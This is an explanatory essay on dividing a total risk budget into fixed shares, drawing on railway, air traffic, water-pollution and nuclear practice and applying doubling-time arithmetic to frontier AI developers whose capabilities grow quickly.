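# Fixed risk shares and fast-changing AI systems

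## How engineers divide a total risk target into shares

A risk budget is the total risk that an authority or organisation is willing to accept from a set of sources over a stated period. A source's risk share is the part of that total the authority assigns to it, and the source must stay within it. Engineers call this division apportionment, or allocation. They use it in railway signalling, air traffic control and spaceflight, usually while the system is still being designed. Each supplier then has to show that its own part of the system stays within its share.

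The idea has also come up for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A signalling system can stay much the same for years after approval, while an AI developer may replace or extend its models several times a year. Such frequent changes could make the method unworkable or only mean recalculating the shares more often, depending on what the method needs to work.

### Why anyone divides a total

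European air traffic control is a simple example. EUROCONTROL's *TLS Apportionment Method* (2003), a draft guide from the European air navigation organisation, starts from a target for the whole service. Air traffic management may directly contribute to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. A manufacturer of radar displays needs a figure for the display itself. It cannot test a display against the overall target, because that target counts aircraft accidents, and a failed display leads to an accident only if other things go wrong at the same time.

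Regulators used to write detailed rules and inspect for compliance, which avoided the need to divide a total risk target among systems. In EUROCONTROL's view, this shifted much of the responsibility from the companies to the regulators. Under a numerical target, the service provider must again prove that it meets the requirement, but may choose how to do so. Somebody then has to work out what the target implies for every system underneath, a problem that EUROCONTROL traces to the introduction of a single overall target.

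Railways have a further reason to agree on shares, because a train that crosses a border carries its on-board equipment onto track that a different company equipped under a different authority. If both sides keep to the agreed figures, the second country can accept the train without rechecking its signalling equipment.

### From deaths per year to failures per hour

Railway signalling keeps trains a safe distance apart and prevents conflicting movements. *Functional apportioning of safety requirements on railway signalling systems* (Skogstad and Løkberg, 2005), based on work at the research institute SINTEF for the Norwegian railway authority, describes a method for dividing the risk of signalling failure. The method starts with the tolerable loss of life, which is the number of deaths a year from railway operations that society will accept. Setting that number is a political question. The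 next step is to set the signalling quota, the number of those deaths that signalling may cause. Engineers then divide the quota among the functions that keep trains safe, such as enforcing a speed limit, and divide each function's part among the pieces of equipment that carry it out.

Somewhere along this path the unit has to change, because society counts deaths and a supplier counts failures. The tolerable hazard rate makes the link. A hazard is a state that could lead to an accident, for instance a train with permission to enter an occupied section of track. Its tolerable hazard rate is the highest frequency, normally per hour, at which the hazard may occur while the resulting risk stays acceptable. To get it, an engineer takes the risk allowed for that hazard and divides by the harm expected each time it occurs:

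tolerable hazard rate = allowed risk ÷ (chance that the hazard causes an accident × chance that a person on board dies in it)

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, divided a total risk target into shares for a pilot line of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which shows the driver the permitted speed and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. The calculations are in *Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis for Interoperability* (2005), a document from the EEIG ERTMS Users Group, an association of European railways.

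| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk from ETCS | starting figure | 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ victims per passenger-hour |
| Part for the pilot line, which uses only some ETCS functions | × 0.7 | 1.61 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Part for random failures, including handling errors | × 0.1 | 1.61 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Part for each of 13 hazards | ÷ 13 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹² |
| Tolerable hazard rate at 200 km/h | ÷ 0.01 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ hazards per hour |

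The last division uses an estimate that one passenger in a hundred dies in such an accident at 200 km/h. Deutsche Bahn also assumed, cautiously, that every hazard ends in an accident. The resulting limit is one hazard of each kind in about 8 billion hours, or some 900,000 years of continuous running. That is too long to test, so suppliers have to show they meet the limit by analysing the design and using failure data on its components.

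The tolerable rate depends heavily on the harm per accident. At 40 km/h, the estimated chance of death falls to 4 in 10,000, and the tolerable rate for the same hazards becomes 25 times higher. For a wrong speed limit past track works, the estimated chance of death is 0.77, and the tolerable rate falls to 1.61 × 10⁻¹².

Several values in the table were choices rather than results of measurement, including the 10 per cent for random failures and the equal split among thirteen hazards. Deutsche Bahn described the equal split as a first approach. When its engineers compared the split with the supplier's own analysis of causes, they found that they could relax the requirements by a factor of up to ten, because a few causes lay behind several hazards and the equal split had counted them repeatedly. They concluded that the system must meet the total, but that the distribution of that total among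 the hazards may change with the design.

British engineers filled in the same list of hazards very differently. For the failure to withdraw a train's permission to proceed when danger arises, Deutsche Bahn arrived at 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour at 200 km/h, while the British figure was 10⁻⁴, nearly a million times looser. The British engineers reasoned that drivers and signallers would also go on using voice communication, and that a stricter figure would make the radio link much more expensive. For a movement authorised by mistake, they chose 10⁻⁹ because it was about the best anyone could realistically achieve, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths. A risk share therefore describes a piece of equipment together with the rules and people around it. Without voice radio, the British figure would lose its justification even if the equipment stayed the same.

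### Who sets the figures

*Railway applications* (2001), a report on allocating safety requirements from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, divides the work between a railway authority and a supplier. The railway authority defines what the railway needs, identifies the hazards, derives a tolerable hazard rate for each and checks that the resulting risk is acceptable. Its task ends when it gives the supplier the list of hazards and their rates. The supplier then chooses an architecture, analyses what could cause each hazard and allocates the rates to functions and subsystems, and then to equipment. A safety authority must approve both parties' work.

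Engineers can estimate how fast a relay wears out from other relays, but the figures do not cover everything that can go wrong. A software mistake, if there is one, is present from the first day, and the CENELEC committee agreed that it is not feasible to put a number on faults of that kind. The committee instead uses safety integrity levels, which are grades of required confidence that each correspond to a band of tolerable hazard rates. A stricter band requires stricter methods for design and checking. The number for a software-based function therefore relies on a judgement that careful development keeps design errors rare enough.

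### When shares add and when they multiply

Dividing a total risk target into shares is sound only if the shares combine to give that total, and how they combine depends on how the system's parts can fail.

In an invented example, a system has a total risk target of 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. Three functions, speed supervision, position measurement and the radio link, can each cause the accident alone, so their failure rates add. The designer could give them shares of 5, 3 and 2. If position measurement turns out to need only 2, the designer can raise the radio link's share to 3 and keep the total at 10.

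ETCS itself uses this kind of split. *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), by UNISIG, the consortium of signalling manufacturers, limits the on-board equipment to 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the system's central hazard, a train exceeding the safe speed or distance. Of this, 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ goes to the on-board functions proper and 0.33 × 10⁻⁹ to the on-board side of the transmission between train and track. The trackside equipment has the same total and split. For a lesser hazard, wrong interaction with the driver when ETCS is not supervising the train, the on-board equipment gets the whole allowance because UNISIG considers the trackside contribution negligible.

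Now suppose that a function has two redundant channels, and that it fails dangerously only if both fail on the same journey. Here the probabilities multiply. If the budget for the function is one in a million per journey, each channel may fail once in a thousand journeys:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is an enormous relief for the supplier, who can meet a very demanding target with two quite ordinary channels. (The multiplication works for probabilities over a fixed period. An engineer cannot simply multiply two hourly rates, because the answer also depends on how long a failed channel goes unnoticed.)

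The relief depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, that disables both. The probability that both channels fail together is about 0.00001 from the shared cause, plus roughly 0.000001 from coincidence. The function's failure probability is therefore about 11 times its budget, even though each channel still meets its own requirement.

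CENELEC defines a dependent failure as one whose probability is not the simple product of the individual probabilities. When the supplier divides a hazard rate among functions, those functions must have no common cause of failure. At the lower level of equipment, items only need to have no random common cause of failure. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Reliability Analysis* (2005) that allocation methods typically assume no interaction between components and tend to leave out the environment, human behaviour and software, so the resulting estimates are too optimistic. The FAA wants a separate analysis of the whole vehicle to catch what the allocation missed.

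A designer who multiplies the chances of several failures and ignores their shared causes will be too lax, possibly by a wide margin. Adding the chances is safer, because the chance that at least one of the failures happens can never exceed their sum, whether or not they are related. A designer who adds correct estimates and ignores the overlap will be too strict, as Deutsche Bahn was with its thirteen hazards.

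Neither calculation can account for deliberate attacks. UNISIG leaves forged radio messages out of its numerical targets because nobody can estimate the rate of malicious attacks. For those messages, it relies on encryption and a qualitative argument about who holds the keys. Railway engineers could treat attacks separately, but an AI risk budget that did so would omit a large part of the risk, because much of the concern about AI is that people will use a model to do harm on purpose.

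### The point at which the numbers stop moving

The authority has to define the system and its use before it can list the hazards, and it needs that list before it can set rates. The supplier then needs an architecture to divide the rates into shares. The shares are still negotiable at this stage, and the German pilot line shows how far they can shift. They become fixed once the safety authority approves the design analysis, and the supplier must then prove that a particular piece of equipment meets each share.

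That proof depends on knowing which equipment the rate covers. UNISIG notes that no standard fixes the physical border between the ETCS equipment and the rest of the train, and it requires the supplier to state where the equipment ends. It also bases the rates on a reference journey with assumed operating conditions, after trying variations such as different amounts of time in each operating mode.

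Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to fix safety requirements early. *Safety allocations methodology for a new train* (2017), a paper from the rolling-stock industry, describes a "frozen technical specification", which includes safety requirements, as a foundation for selling one product for use in many different trains. A manufacturer that reopened the requirements for each customer would lose most of the saving from reusing the product.

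The upper levels of the division are meant to last longest. EUROCONTROL expected its total to stand until 2015, twelve years after the draft, and to tighten after that. Deutsche Bahn's engineers expected their hazard analysis to survive changes in technology and operating rules because it described hazards in terms of what the railway does rather than how the equipment does it. CENELEC similarly allows the authority to carry out the risk analysis once for the whole railway, but it requires a new design analysis for every new architecture. It calls a review of both "prudent" after safety-related changes, while some other industries impose stricter change controls after approval.

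CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007) repeats the method almost unchanged. NEN's *Safety related electronic systems for signalling* (2018), the Dutch edition of a European standard, lists the 2007 report among the documents it replaces.

### What AI developers use at present

Frontier AI has no generally used equivalent of the tolerable hazard rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares the field with industries that state limits in numbers. American aviation rules limit failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing to at most one per billion flight hours, and the aviation regulator sets that figure for every manufacturer. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance, for example at finding and exploiting software flaws, that oblige the developer to take certain protective measures once a model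 reaches them.

Each developer writes its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. Ziosi and colleagues describe some companies that will not release a model, or will stop developing it, once it crosses a threshold. Others set a series of thresholds, each of which requires stronger safeguards. Both approaches use capability as a proxy for risk. The thresholds are based on what a model can do and leave out much of what determines how often harm would follow, such as the number of people who want to cause it.

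A risk budget would have to set an acceptable level of total risk, which is the weakest part of risk management. Ziosi and colleagues find that determining overall risk acceptance "remains underdeveloped", with developers judging one type of risk at a time and saying little or nothing about how the judgements combine. Many also assess marginal risk, the extra risk of a new model relative to a baseline such as the developer's previous model or a competitor's current one. If every release adds only a little risk to the last, the total can climb without any single decision looking unreasonable. A fixed total would expose that increase, which is perhaps the best reason to consider one.

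A risk budget across AI developers faces serious obstacles. It needs likelihood estimates for events with little or no history. It also needs a common unit, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that harms as different as cyberattacks, loss of privacy and help with biological weapons can be measured on one scale. Their April 2026 account of current practice contains no numerical total shared by several developers. An undated web page, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, suggests combining allocation formulas from finance with safety integrity levels and payments that reward honest reporting of risk, but acknowledges that verification is the weakest part of the scheme for AI. Without a track record, a budget across AI developers has to be examined on its merits.

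### An invented budget for three developers

In an example with invented figures, an authority accepts a total of 10 units of risk a year from one kind of catastrophe. A unit can be any small fixed probability, say one in a million. Considering only one kind of catastrophe avoids the problem of a common scale. Three developers, A, B and C, hold shares of the total, and the authority keeps one unit as an unassigned reserve for growth, newcomers or mistakes.

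| Holder | Share | Estimated risk at the start | Margin (share ÷ estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reserve | 1 | none | none |
| Total | 10 | 4.5 | |

The example assumes that any one of the developers could cause the catastrophe alone, so their risks add, as they do for the functions of a train. The risks can still be added if the developers share a weakness, such as an attack method that works on all three developers' models, as long as each estimate already counts it. Unlike a railway, the example has no overall designer who can change how A, B and C fit together, and the authority can only assign them limits.

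At the start, the estimated risks add up to less than half of the budget. Each developer uses exactly half of its share, so if one later reaches its limit before the others, it will be because its risk grew faster, not because the authority gave it a smaller share relative to its initial risk.

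## What a stable system means, and how long a share lasts without one

Suppose the authority in the example assigns its shares in January and plans to review them in December. Until then it relies on four premises:

1. Each holder's risk stays below its share.
2. The list of holders stays complete.
3. Each holder remains the same identifiable thing.
4. The estimate of each holder's risk remains valid.

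The shares of A, B and C add up to 9, so the total risk stays within the budget of 10 as long as no developer exceeds its share and none is missing from the authority's list. An unlisted fourth developer with a risk of 2 would not push the total over the budget in January, when the estimates for the other three add up to 4.5. But once those three reached the limits of their shares, the fourth would bring the total to 11, even though every developer on the list would still be complying.

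The remaining two premises concern what the authority can know. It can only estimate a developer's risk, and only for particular models and conditions of use. If B buys another AI company, its share of 3 covers activities that nobody assessed. If the January tests understated A's risk by half, A has been at its limit of 4 from the first day, although nothing about A has changed.

Railways meet these premises reasonably well, because the authority knows the suppliers and their equipment, and components age slowly. Since even these components age, a system counts as stable if the margin can absorb whatever changes before the next review.

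### The lifetime of a share

Suppose a holder's risk starts at r and doubles every D months. After t months it has grown to r × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to the share s and solving for t gives the time at which the share runs out:

t = D × log₂(s/r)

The ratio s/r is the margin, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings it allows. A margin of 2 allows one doubling, a margin of 4 allows two, and a margin of 10 allows about 3.3.

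| Margin | Lifetime if risk doubles every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 23 months | 13 months |

A tenfold margin lasts barely longer when risk doubles every four months than a twofold margin does when risk doubles every year. A hypothetical relay whose failure rate doubles only every 20 years would take almost three years to use up a margin of just 1.1.

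Rearranging the formula gives an exact definition of stability. A holder is stable enough for a review period of T months if its risk takes at least T ÷ log₂(margin) months to double. For a yearly review, a margin of 2 requires a doubling time of at least 12 months, while a margin of 10 requires only about 3.6. Whether a developer is stable enough therefore depends on the margin.

Risk might instead grow by a fixed amount, g, each month, and the share would then last (s − r) ÷ g months. If a developer's risk starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 a month, it first doubles after four months. A margin of 2 therefore lasts four months, the same as with exponential growth, but a margin of 10 lasts 36 months, compared with 13 under exponential growth. The shape of the growth hardly matters for a small margin, but an authority that grants a large one is relying on an assumption about that shape.

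Risk can exceed one share without exceeding the total allowed. If C's risk doubles every four months while A's and B's stay the same, C reaches its share of 2 after four months. After eight months its risk is 4, twice its share, but the total is only 7.5. The total reaches the limit of 10 after almost eleven months. For nearly seven months, C would exceed its share while the public faced no more risk than the authority had accepted, because C would be using the unused parts of A's and B's shares.

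That room disappears if the others grow too. If all three double every four months, they exceed their shares at the same time, and the total passes 10 about 18 days later. This case seems more likely among developers that compete closely and use similar methods, so an authority would be unwise to treat a single breach as harmless just because the total is still within its limit.

### How fast measured capabilities grow

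Nobody has measured D for the risk of an AI catastrophe. But researchers have measured how fast AI capabilities grow, and those rates are plausible inputs for the formula.

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

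In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a revised set of tasks and new test software. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days using the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months. With a margin of 2, a share lasts for one doubling time, which these figures put at between four and seven months.

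Even people close to the data have trouble predicting the pace. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by early March Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and that she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

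The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the top of the range is 5.5 times the central figure. If a risk estimate were too low by the same factor, and risk doubled every four months, a tenfold margin would last about three and a half months instead of 13. Uncertainty about a developer's current level of risk can shorten the margin's life more than uncertainty about how fast that risk is growing.

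*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found a similar imbalance. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time as well.

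A steady doubling time may also hide differences in how hard each doubling is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

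Results from actual work are less consistent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, covers the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, doubling in seven months. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, equivalent to doubling in about five months. The rate of growth therefore differed with task length, and neither rate can continue for long because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

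In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

METR's own latest tests partly support him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of public models, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. This is only partly reassuring for a risk budget, because progress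 is fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, and some dangerous tasks are of that kind. An attacker who tries to break into a computer system, for example, knows at once whether it worked.

The formula also treats D as constant, but D may be shrinking. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, but considered that number very uncertain.

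Since October 2025, progress on a benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry, identifies it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If risk sped up in the same proportion, a margin meant to last 12 months would last a little over six. Because the index's zero point is arbitrary, it can show that progress has accelerated but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Zvi also notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models, so an authority without access to them might learn that a share had run out only after it happened.

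Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. This evidence makes a doubled pace plausible but far from established.

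### From capability to risk

The formula can't reliably give the real lifetime of a share from any of these doubling times, partly because METR's original tasks all came from software engineering and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, and an AI's skill with software may be of limited help to someone trying to grow a pathogen.

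The larger problem, as with capability thresholds, is that risk depends on more than capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models the risk of an attack using four factors: how many people or groups attempt it, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. A more capable model can affect all four factors or almost none of them.

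Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success for anyone who has completed the steps before it. The whole attack then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If a new model doubles the chance at every step, the attack succeeds 16 times in 10,000, so a single release is enough to use up a tenfold margin. If the model doubles the chance at only one step, the risk doubles. If it helps only with writing a plan that attackers could already find in a library, the risk may not change.

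Risk can therefore grow faster or slower than capability. If risk rose with the square of capability, for example, and capability doubled every four months, risk would double every two months. Risk could also jump when a model first manages a step that had stopped nearly everyone. The lifetime formula doesn't help in that case, because all that matters is whether the margin is bigger than the jump.

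A safeguard that blocks 90 per cent of harmful attempts, by contrast, cuts the risk from those attempts tenfold, which offsets about 13 months of growth if the risk doubles every four months. But this reduction happens only once, and the underlying risk keeps growing. After a year, the underlying risk would be eight times its original level, and the safeguard would hold the actual risk to 0.8 times the original. If someone then found a reliable way around the safeguard, the actual risk would immediately rise tenfold.

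Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm directly linked to AI to test such models properly. The measured growth rates can still show how quickly a share could run out if risk kept pace with capability, but they do not show that risk does keep pace.

### Buying time with a margin or reserve

An authority could respond by leaving more room from the start, either with a larger margin for each holder or with more of the budget in reserve. American regulators do something like this when they divide up allowable water pollution.

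Under the Clean Water Act, a total maximum daily load limits how much of a pollutant may enter a body of water that fails to meet quality standards. A Wisconsin rule defines this limit as the sum of four parts: a share for point sources, such as a factory's discharge pipe; a share for diffuse sources, such as farmland; a margin of safety; and a reserve capacity for new or expanding point sources.

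The law requires the margin of safety because regulators' knowledge is incomplete. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* describes it as protection against uncertainty in the data and in the calculations that link pollution sources to water quality. The margin can be set aside explicitly or come from cautious assumptions. ADEQ (2005), Arkansas's environmental regulator, used both methods in its limits for the Boeuf River. For chloride, sulfate and dissolved solids, it set aside 10 per cent of the total. For cloudiness, it assumed that suspended particles never settle out of the water, which overstates their effect.

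Regulators disagree about whether the margin of safety may also cover growth. Werbach (2010), in slides on what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves, says that the margin is permanent and that nobody can use it later for growth. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* allows an explicit margin to include reserve capacity for population growth or the effects of climate change. Werbach's rule is safer for AI, because a developer that uses the margin to grow still has the same measurement error and less room for it.

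The reserves can be small. In one table of phosphorus limits from Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources, a stretch of river called K106 may receive 487 pounds a year. Farmland and other diffuse sources get 460 pounds, permitted point sources get 4.5, and 22 are in reserve. The reserve is nearly five times what the existing point sources get, but under 5 per cent of the total. If all the pollution there grew by 1 per cent a year, the reserve would last between four and five years. If the pollution doubled every four months, the reserve would last eight days.

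The same arithmetic applies to the AI example. Suppose the holders have filled their shares and all keep growing at the same rate. A reserve that makes up a fraction f of the budget then lasts another D × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

| Part of the budget in reserve | Extra time if risk doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 days | 9 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 12 months | 4 months |
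| 75% | 24 months | 8 months |
| 87.5% | 36 months | 12 months |

To gain one more doubling time, the authority has to halve the part of the budget it hands out. A reserve of 10 per cent is useful for admitting a small newcomer or correcting a minor error, but it gives almost no protection against exponential growth.

Larger margins have the same drawback. With a doubling every four months, risk grows eightfold in a year, so a budget of 10 would last the year only if the three developers started with a combined risk of 1.25. Their estimates add up to 4.5, so they would have to eliminate almost three quarters of their risk on the first day, perhaps by withdrawing products, and most of the budget would then go unused for months. To last two years, they would have to start below 0.16. The authority could instead raise the budget to 36 and require no cuts, but then it would no longer be enforcing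 the limit it had chosen.

A margin also has to cover more than growth. Ziosi and colleagues write that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a safety margin should account for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that missed some of what a model could do, and safeguards that people might bypass or switch off. Suppose a developer with a tenfold margin sets aside a factor of 2.3 for measurement error, a figure borrowed from the time-horizon analysis, and a factor of 2 for failing safeguards. That leaves a factor of about 2.2 for growth, which lasts four and a half months at a doubling every four months.

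In water regulation, the EPA likewise recommends that each total maximum daily load document supplement the margin with a plan for monitoring whether the limits are working.

Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies "often fail to incorporate safety margins" when they apply their capability thresholds, even though regulatory documents call for such margins. Without a margin, a company can assess a model as just below a threshold and release it without the stronger safeguards, leaving no room for any later improvement. In the formula, the margin is then about 1 and the share's lifetime is close to zero.

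## How nuclear plants and medical software change after approval

An engineer could object that all complex systems change after approval. Nuclear plants replace valves and adopt new fuel, hospitals install new versions of diagnostic software, and their regulators handle these changes. If a reactor can change for decades under a fixed risk limit, change alone is not a reason to reject fixed shares for AI developers.

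The objection is right that change alone is no reason, but regulators handle change with particular methods that work only under certain conditions. American regulators can calculate how much each change to a nuclear plant adds to the risk, and they can approve a range of changes to medical software in advance.

### Calculating the risk of a change to a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant based on a documented design and set of operating rules. The owner needs the NRC's permission to change anything important in either. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an owner can support such a request by calculating how the change would affect risk. The guide applies to reactors cooled by ordinary water. Owners may use other methods.

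The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation that severely damage the reactor's fuel. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a hundred reactors would together have about one such accident in a century. The building around the reactor may still keep the radioactive material from escaping, so a second measure counts only accidents with a large release before emergency services can protect people nearby. The limits for these large early releases are ten times lower, and a change has to meet both sets of limits.

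Core damage accidents at nuclear plants happen too rarely for engineers to measure their frequency by counting them, so they estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake, and work out what follows if each safety system works or fails. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. To assess a proposed change to the plant, they update the model to match and recalculate the total.

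The limits come from a safety goal much like the railways' tolerable loss of life. The risk from a nuclear plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the other risks the public faces. The NRC uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for an individual's risk of dying of cancer after an accident, because it can compare that frequency with a limit without modelling how radiation spreads and whom it harms.

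| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC can still reject a request after considering it. If a plant's total risk appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the focus should be on reducing it, even when the requested increase is very small. The NRC acknowledges that it could have let owners drop every measure that adequate protection does not strictly require. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the calculations are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

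### Blurred limits and layers of defence

The NRC calls the lines between the three categories "intentionally blurry". A risk model may treat all the pipe breaks in a range of sizes as the most severe one, and it leaves out influences that nobody knows how to calculate, such as how well the plant's organisation works. Its results are therefore approximate, and an increase of 0.98 in a million is not meaningfully safer than one of 1.02 in a million. The NRC reviews a request more closely as its figures approach a line, and an owner whose figures are slightly over the line can still argue that the calculation was too cautious.

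This flexibility applies only when the NRC makes the decision. Some plant owners have permission to approve certain changes themselves, and for those changes the risk guidelines are firm limits. If the calculated risk exceeds the guideline, the owner has to take the case to the NRC. An AI developer that judges its own releases is in the same position, so it should have firm limits too, however uncertain its risk estimates are.

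To get approval, the plant must also keep its defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection, even if the risk number is low. The design should make accidents unlikely to start, safety systems should prevent core damage if one does, the containment should hold any radioactive material, and emergency plans should protect people if it escapes. These layers offer some protection against failures that nobody foresaw. The risk model leaves those failures out, so an owner can't weaken a layer on the basis of the model alone.

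The NRC also expects owners to check that a change does not introduce a common cause of failure or rely too much on inspections and procedures to make up for weaker equipment. If the effects are uncertain, owners should introduce the change in phases. Afterwards, they have to monitor whether the equipment performs as assumed in the calculation.

### Sixty small changes

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000, or 50 in a million. Its owner makes 60 changes, each of which adds 0.9 in a million and so passes the test for the smallest increases:

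50 + (60 × 0.9) = 104 in a million

The plant's total risk is now above 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, a line it crossed with the 56th change. If each increase had been ten times as large, the plant would have reached the same total after six changes, but the owner would have had to show each time that the total was acceptable, and the NRC would not normally consider a seventh. The smallest category has no such limit, because a 61st change would still add less than 1 in a million, and a total 4 per cent above the line is hardly "considerably higher", the condition that should prompt a search for reductions.

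Section C.6.3.2 of the guide, on cumulative risk, is meant to protect against this. Ideally, the owner's risk model already includes every past change, so each new calculation starts from the plant as it is now. If the owner has submitted changes to the NRC but not yet added them to the model, it should report the calculated effect of each one and any compensating measures. As the plant approaches a guideline, the owner should also report the combined effect of earlier changes and the trend. A reviewer with that record would see the total rise from 50 to 104, but someone would still have to decide when to stop the increase.

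The 60 changes take 60 years at one a year and 5 years at one a month. The final risk is the same, but on the monthly schedule engineers have a twelfth of the time to update the model and learn how the altered equipment behaves. Developers who make frequent small updates to their AI systems are closer to the monthly schedule.

### Changes a plant can make without asking

Plant owners can make many changes without prior NRC approval if they meet the criteria in a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, adapted this approach for newer reactors that do not use ordinary water for cooling. Licences for these reactors rely more heavily on calculated risk, and the older criteria may not suit them. In June 2026, the NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (Regulatory Guide 1.261) accepted the adapted method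 as a voluntary alternative.

NEI's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) sets out the method. It has nine criteria, and an owner must get approval before making a change that meets any one of them. The criteria include whether the change would push the plant's cumulative risk over its target, introduce a significant new kind of accident or alter the overall assessment of defence in depth. Owners also need permission to depart from the approved method of calculating safety, so they cannot make a change look acceptable simply by measuring it differently.

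Several of NEI's examples show how a harmless-looking change can affect safety. In one, a plant wants to upgrade a heat exchanger and has to remove a concrete wall to reach it. The wall protects two cooling-water pumps from flooding, so removing it permanently makes a new kind of accident possible. In another, the owner plans to build a hydrogen factory next to the reactor. The reactor stays the same, but an explosion at the factory could damage its cooling equipment. The owner needs approval in both cases.

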